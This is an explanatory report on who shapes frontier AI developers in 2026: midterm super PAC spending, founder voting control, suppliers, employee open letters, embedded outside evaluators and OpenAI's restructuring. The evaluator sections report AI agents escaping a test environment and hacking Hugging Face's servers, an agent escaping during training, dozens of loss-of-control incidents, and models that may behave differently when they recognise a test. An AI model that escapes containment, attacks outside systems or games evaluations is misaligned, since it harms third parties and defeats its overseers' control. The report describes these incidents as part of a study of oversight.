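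The money may have been meant mainly to warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that the network wanted politicians to be too frightened to regulate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If the warning worked, legislators would have held back bills they might otherwise have introduced. But the race also mobilised the network's opponents. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI's employees, and Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC, launched in June to oppose industry groups.

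Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Graham took over her late brother's seat in July, and President Trump then chose her for the race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Published figures for the money behind Graham range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest covers only American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. The highest also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC that *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes as closely linked to the network. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million.

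The support may even have hurt Graham. She had called for more data centres, the large and often unpopular buildings that house AI chips, and Andrews nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". A pro-Democratic group ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were funding her campaign. But Republicans also lost in Texas and other places they usually win, so she might have lost without any AI money.

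### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future had a win rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have an even chance. If its money has no effect, it should still expect about 43 wins out of 48, slightly more than Leading the Future's 41. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a record like Leading the Future's is possible even if the group's money didn't influence who won.

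Public First's record doesn't show much influence on the results either. It won 10 of its 17 races, which is close to what chance would produce even if all of them had been coin-tosses. Its strongest case might be the North Carolina primary of Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and received more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. NDTV Profit reported that she won narrowly. If so, the money could have mattered, but Miller and colleagues wrote that she "sailed" to victory.

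Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a donor who wants access. Helping a candidate who is certain to win is more useful to that donor than helping one who will probably lose, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that politicians notice donors. The advertisements fit this explanation too. One supporting the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy quoted Trump as saying she "will never let you down" and didn't mention AI. Such an advertisement gives the candidate a reason to be grateful, but her voters haven't endorsed anyone's AI policy.

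Politicians don't always adopt the positions of the funders who support them. Leading the Future spent $2 million on behalf of Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, but he later came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails. The California Democrat Jimmy Panetta, who received nearly $600,000 of support, emphasised innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position. He may well have held that view already, in which case the support didn't change his mind.

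A better test is what these politicians do in office, but the new Congress hasn't voted on anything yet. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a network with enough friendly senators could block a bill even if most of its candidates in close races had lost. But the 60-vote rule also makes it hard for Leading the Future to get Congress to pass the law it wants, which would override state laws. If Congress does nothing, state laws will stand, including New York's RAISE Act once it takes effect in January.

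### What the exit polls add

Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing WIRED, reported that 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them.

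These results are good evidence that AI was unpopular, but weaker evidence that it decided the election. A voter who would have chosen the Democrat anyway can sincerely call AI a major factor. The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC not focused on AI, spent over $558 million and lost all five of its top races. Under these conditions, AI donors who backed Republicans would probably have done badly whatever voters thought of AI.

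Data centres and frontier AI are also different issues. A person who votes against a data centre may worry about noise or the electricity bill and have no opinion about whether Anthropic should release its next model. The ballot measures gave local people direct influence over where companies can build, and perhaps indirect influence over how fast they can train new models, but did not address safeguards or who gets access.

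Politicians may not draw this distinction. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said he expected members of Congress to fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. If he is right, ordinary voters gained influence over AI policy in 2026 despite being heavily outspent.

### Competing elites

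AI industry money backed both sides in the midterms, so it is too simple to say that the industry buys the rules it wants. Fortune (2026) described the Bores primary as the only contest until then in which both sides fought over the same seat. This rivalry offers some protection against capture by a single company, because each network could challenge the other's claims and politicians who disliked one could turn to the other for support.

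The two sides also have much in common. According to a comparison posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over whether federal law should override state law. Both depend on fortunes made from AI, and competition between elites with such similar interests is pluralist only in the thin sense. Neither side campaigned for a halt to frontier development, so voters could follow the whole argument between them without hearing much about that option.

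Other groups spent smaller sums. Riccardi reported in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. UA.News reported in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates, who both lost. The two AI-funded networks together spent about 18 times as much as Tomorrow Together.

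OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but neither network plans to stop. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028. Public First wants to make AI a main issue in that year's presidential race and to influence elections for governor, state legislature and state attorney general, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Because attorneys general enforce some of the new AI laws, as New York's will from January, a developer's money could help elect the official who decides whether to fine it.

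## How much influence do investors, suppliers and staff have?

Shareholders, suppliers and employees deal with a developer directly, whereas political donors have to work through elected officials. No developer can train a frontier model without capital, chips and skilled researchers. But most investors have accepted shares with few or no votes, and employees have rarely threatened to quit as a group.

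### Who holds the votes

Shareholders normally control a company by electing its board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Founders who want to raise money from outsiders without giving them control can sell shares with fewer votes than their own, or none. Frontier developers have done much to limit investors' control.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Major outside owners |
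|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four directors and the seven founders decide the other three | Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), without general votes |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% | Microsoft (about 27%) |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Alphabet's public shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Public shareholders |
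| xAI | Its parent company SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | SpaceX's other shareholders |

The OpenAI figures come from The American Bazaar and date from October 2025, so later investment may have diluted those stakes. The Anthropic stakes come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and describe the company just after it listed on Nasdaq in November.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A majority of them decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in line with the public's. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the vote through ordinary shares, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together they could cast about 61 per cent. Unlike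 Mark Zuckerberg, who can settle a vote at Meta by himself, Dario Amodei can't outvote his co-founders.

Shareholders who object can still complain publicly, but that may not achieve much. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted and they lacked the votes to make it act. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

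Investors have more leverage before they hand over their money. In 2025 SoftBank reportedly made $22.5 billion in funding for OpenAI conditional on the company completing its restructuring (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025). OpenAI already wanted to restructure, so the condition probably affected its urgency more than its decision.

Anthropic did not need to make such a concession to raise money. In September it asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It then raised about $117 billion after fees from the listing and a private share sale.

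A listing can still give investors influence through the share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount its stock for this reason. The shares closed on 20 November about 7 per cent above their offer price, though the offer price may already have included a discount.

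Anthropic may also have adjusted how it presents itself to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the listing document as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did warn in the document that its decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI may soon face the same pressures, since Axios expected it to publish its own listing documents.

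### Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation

Both companies have an unusual body meant to protect the public interest from investors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is vacant.

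The trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. They can't fire Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but they could replace directors until a majority was willing to fire him. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, so a trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous can't block its release.

The trust also has to use its powers promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that a director resigned in May and the trustees still hadn't filled the seat in early October. The trust's appointees then held only half of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break ties. The trustees are not publicly known to have ever used their powers against management's wishes.

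A supermajority can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that investors could use this kind of power. Since the listing, the founders look like the bigger threat to the trust's independence. Other employees now have a special class of share with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would then protect the public better when staff disagree with the founders than when both make the same mistake.

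The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct power, a veto on new model releases. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the non-profit gained this veto through agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which followed a public campaign over the restructuring. But Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so using the veto might mean overruling a decision they had helped to make. The Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion in 2025, also gains value as OpenAI grows. That money could pay for a lot of medical research, so even a conscientious director has a reason to favour growth.

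### What suppliers can do

In the private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC subsidiary bought $26 billion of shares without general voting rights. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Suppliers get their rights from contracts instead. Zinner explains that these contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier could presumably use these terms to pressure Anthropic, but Zinner found no evidence that any had. The share sale weakened some of this leverage, because Google and AMD paid at once $12.5 billion that they had promised only if Anthropic met certain conditions.

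Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September. It would struggle to earn enough to meet these commitments if it stopped releasing better models. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investment on this scale will prevent developers from slowing down. That seems too strong for the next year, because Anthropic has raised more than enough to cover the payments due, but it is more plausible after that. Suppliers don't have to demand anything for this pressure to exist, because Anthropic's managers know what the company owes.

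But suppliers depend on developers too. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off would lose one of its largest customers and probably damage its own investment in the company. A threat to do so is more credible if the developer can't buy computing power elsewhere. Microsoft once had this advantage over OpenAI because their 2019 agreement made it OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI can now buy elsewhere, but Microsoft kept contractual access to its models until 2032. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* adds that an independent panel must now verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans at most valuable work.

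In the clearest case of a supplier affecting a release, Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the Commerce Department's June directive, though nothing public indicates that Amazon wanted that outcome. The case involved neither votes nor contracts. Amazon had the skill to test the model and officials took its report seriously, which mattered more that week than its stake in Anthropic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

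On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later it had 1,224 signatories, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter noted that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might greatly speed up progress. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The letter did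 not ask any company to slow down on its own.

According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Google and Meta are not known to have done so. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman told reporters he had already discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

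When Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators, he also called publicly for the industry to slow down. The letter may have made this easier by showing how many employees would approve. But he had signed the letter himself, so it can't have changed his mind. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators in its October listing document and treated the rest of the plan as something the whole industry would have to do together. There is no public sign yet of the international system that the signatories wanted.

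### Resignations and warnings

Employees can resign if their company won't make the changes they want. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, stayed, although he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Amodei called for a slowdown days after Coxon left, but there is no evidence that the resignation prompted him to do so.

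The resignation with the largest known effect on the industry was probably that of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI as a group in 2020 and built a company that now competes with it for customers, researchers and chips. They gained far more influence over AI by leaving than most dissenters do, but they also added another company to the race that many of Anthropic's employees now want to slow.

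Speaking out can be risky for employees who stay at a company. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they also called for protection from retaliation.

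California has since met part of this demand. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so it might not protect a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training models. It also doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper.

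Some employees prefer not to be named even when their bosses agree with them. A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, posted by akrolsmir (2026), has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. They may have feared future employers or online harassment more than their current managers.

### Bargaining power or agreement?

Staff might influence developers because their skills are scarce and rivals would hire them immediately. Or they might only seem influential because companies accept demands they already favour. Cases in which company leaders and staff wanted different things can help distinguish these explanations.

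In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. This is strong evidence that staff have bargaining power, because the board had full legal authority and gave in only because the company would otherwise have lost almost all its employees. The episode is also a reason for caution about the OpenAI Foundation's veto, since that board was the Foundation's predecessor.

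The staff had unusual advantages in that dispute. Nearly all of them made the same threat, they could move together to another employer, and the board could meet their demand in a day. Their chief executive and their main supplier wanted the same outcome. Staff would find it much harder to force a chief executive to cancel a profitable model.

The dispute over military AI earlier this year is a better test of staff influence. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits like those the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). They were trying to stop the government from playing the companies off against each other. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Staff pressure may have contributed to the limits in OpenAI's deal, but the company may have wanted them for its own reasons.

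Staff had more success when they protested against a political donation, which OpenAI's president then cancelled, perhaps because cancelling it cost the company nothing. "Pacing the Frontier" fits the second explanation best. The signatories made no threat, two of the companies supported the request, and one had helped to write it.

Staff may still have influenced the companies' views. Executives and researchers have argued about safety for years, and managers may have come to favour pacing partly because the people they most needed to keep favoured it. If so, a letter published after years of such arguments would be weak evidence of who had persuaded whom. Staff can probably stop some decisions if enough of them are willing to leave, and they probably influence many others in ways that outsiders can't measure.

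### Whose interests do they represent?

These groups are small, and most members of the public have no way to join them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. The company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Being a member of the public doesn't give someone that right, even if they think the trustees have neglected humanity's interests.

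Employees come closer to representing public opinion on some questions. Most voters in the midterm exit poll were worried about AI, and the staff who signed the July letter wanted a way to slow it down. But nobody elected these employees, and many own shares that would be worth less if development slowed a lot. Their support for pacing despite that financial interest is a reason to take their warnings seriously, but it doesn't show that they would also speak for voters on jobs, electricity bills or who should get access to a restricted model.

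Large investors and suppliers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through DeepMind. Microsoft has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 11 outside launch partners in Project Glasswing, five are now Anthropic shareholders: Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All five run or supply technology that millions of people depend on, so Anthropic could have chosen them for safety reasons alone. But a company that wants to use a restricted model, buy computing capacity or find a rival developer may have to deal with the same few firms.

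## What can evaluators, researchers and civil society groups achieve?

Amazon could test Fable 5 itself, and officials took its report seriously. Most outsiders who test AI models work for small non-profit groups or universities that own no shares in a developer and sell it nothing. They depend on access to the developer's models, which it can grant or refuse. Campaigning groups usually lack even that access, so they must persuade someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator or a judge.

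### What does a tester need?

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur break into a bank's computers. To test this claim, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices) needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If the safeguards are fully in place and the model refuses to help, it might lack the skill, or a filter might have blocked the request, and people find ways around filters.

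Evaluators may need to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples, because this can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning. The raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, can help them explain why the model behaved as it did.

It also matters which version of a model evaluators can test. Until recently, they often received only the final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is far too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that this happened much earlier in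 development than the final checkpoint. A developer's staff may also use a dangerous model internally long before its release. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Some of the risk comes from the developer's procedures, which model tests cannot reveal. California's attorney general alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued until human reviewers intervened about two hours later, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. An evaluator would need incident records and conversations with staff to find a lapse like that.

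An evaluator also has to start early enough for its findings to affect a release. If it can't publish them, the public has to rely on the developer's account of them.

### What the European code promises

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to some of this. The teams that test a model should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers can take account of the security risks of sharing that version.

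The code also says signatories should give some independent evaluators free access after release and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave developers a lot of discretion, and Meta didn't sign. The protection from retaliation covers only evaluators whom a developer has accepted, so it would probably not help a student who probes a chatbot's safeguards from her own account. Terms of use commonly forbid such probing, and the developer could close her account. California's SB 53 wouldn't help her either, since it protects developers' employees.

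### The access evaluators received in 2026

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, got unusually broad access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public report after the developers had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

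A year earlier, evaluations mostly focused on a particular model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model to outside testers, including METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes. The government institutes' position has since become less secure, and Britain's did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

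Time also limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, had only two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the details draw on the investigators' own statements. More access would have been of limited help, because the team already had more records than it could read.

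How much evaluators may say about their access is often unclear. In an online discussion in summer 2026, a METR employee who develops testing methods thought that some details could probably be shared but couldn't remember the exact policy. The employee guessed that if a developer refused access METR needed, METR would say so publicly, usually in its report on the model. For an unannounced model, the employee thought METR would first complain to the developer, and would go to the government if it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. Another participant wrote that Apollo had no access to a version of Fable without the filters that restrict AI research. These are individuals' accounts, not statements of either organisation's policy.

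### Who has been let inside

In September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise than OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice was, surprisingly, Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October it admitted six METR researchers on better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

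Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, have described their terms in some detail. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

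| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff and time | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six researchers | Anthropic can ask for removals in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
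| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of this work was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will use tools that analyse a model's inner workings to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

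OpenAI said assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce, however, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four firms can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in an NPR story carried by HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

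OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has some legitimate reasons for caution, since an outsider with an employee's access could leak trade secrets or a dangerous model. But Anthropic has similar secrets and still gave METR more access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI won't have kept Altman's promise until it grants something like that.

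### Do evaluators hold back?

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid annoying it. Transluce, for example, hasn't settled the details of next year's assessment, and a harsh report this winter could make OpenAI less willing to go ahead. Even an honest evaluator might choose easier questions, or accept the removal of material it could have fought to keep.

The METR employee's comments give this worry some support. The employee wrote that METR was generally not very adversarial with developers day to day, and that there were things it could ask for but didn't. The employee explained that such demands weren't the main obstacle to METR's work as long as it kept editorial control. That may well be right, but an evaluator that had grown too friendly with developers might give the same explanation.

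Pressure on a developer's staff can also keep information from evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Mowshowitz suggests that the firings, justified or not, could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

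There is also good evidence that evaluators criticise the developers they depend on. Apollo argued publicly in September that current access was insufficient for meaningful safety assessments, and OpenAI still chose Apollo in November. Transluce said openly that its access fell short, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and some equipment and workspace. METR has some bargaining power because few organisations can do this work, and a developer that wants a credible report can't easily replace it.

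But most of this criticism is about terms of access or incidents the public already knew about. The harder test is whether an evaluator would reveal damaging information that nobody outside the company knew. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce would sometimes prevent this. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. If Transluce found similar behaviour in one of these models, it could tell OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, but not the public.

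A state can demand information that outside evaluators who rely on a developer's permission can only request. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told state investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these figures, and an incident isn't necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, the investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

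Outside reports can also help a company defend itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that when California sued, OpenAI's spokesman listed the publication of independent reports among the steps the company had taken since the attack. A developer can therefore benefit from giving evaluators access even if it ignores their advice, though this doesn't make the reports less accurate.

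### Can any of them stop a release?

No embedded evaluator is known to have the power to stop a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, and because the supervisor can follow known steps from asking a question to issuing an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator that can only inspect and publish is more like an auditor than a bank supervisor.

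Those with the power to stop something may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Publication can also work without a veto if customers or officials react to it.

Transluce could influence OpenAI's releases indirectly, by persuading the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the committee can exercise the Foundation's veto on releases. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take complaints to it directly. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release against management's wishes. The committee has this role partly because of a dispute that campaigners and two state attorneys general had with OpenAI in 2025.

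### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended this control. American law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce this. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it couldn't safely go ahead if either state's attorney general objected.

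Campaigners appealed to those two officials. On 9 April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A separate coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to keep the non-profit in control. Some critics also wanted to move the charity's assets to an organisation independent of OpenAI.

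OpenAI announced on 5 May that the non-profit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to its discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions".

The attorneys general agreed in October not to oppose the revised plan, in return for commitments from OpenAI. Mondaq published a summary of the main ones:

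- Only the non-profit can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The company has the same mission as the non-profit and must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The non-profit keeps access to the company's research, intellectual property and operational resources.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the non-profit's board must include at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. One of them must be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. California also secured promises that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in the state, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

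Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but the coalition considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The company replaced its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. The charity's assets stayed with the OpenAI Foundation, and the two-director rule lets most of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

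The campaigners' influence is hard to separate from that of the attorneys general, who had a duty to examine the plan anyway and might have reached the same terms without a petition. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the change. The campaigners probably made it harder for the attorneys general to accept a weak deal, and they drew attention to control of the company as well as the price of the charity's stake. But OpenAI made enforceable promises because the attorneys general could have taken it to court. SoftBank's funding condition also put OpenAI under time pressure.

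On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, Bonta sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky.

### A campaign with no regulator behind it

Tom's Guide described an open letter in which several evaluators said that nobody should assess a developer from the inside while also doing other major business with it. Accenture has this kind of relationship with Anthropic, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has ended it. The letter had no legal force, and Anthropic did not need official approval for its choice of Accenture.

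The letter may still have had some effect, since Anthropic later admitted a non-profit evaluator, METR, to its highest tier. But Anthropic was already discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, so it may have intended to admit one anyway. Public information about its agreement with METR also doesn't cover whether later evaluators may have business ties with the company.

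The two campaigns differed in more than legal backing. OpenAI's restructuring involved an enormous sum of money and a long public dispute, whereas few people outside the field would have heard of the evaluators' letter. Even so, the attorneys general could delay the restructuring until OpenAI accepted their terms, while the evaluators could only refuse to work at Anthropic or hope that it would be embarrassed.

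### Have NGOs lost influence over the agenda?

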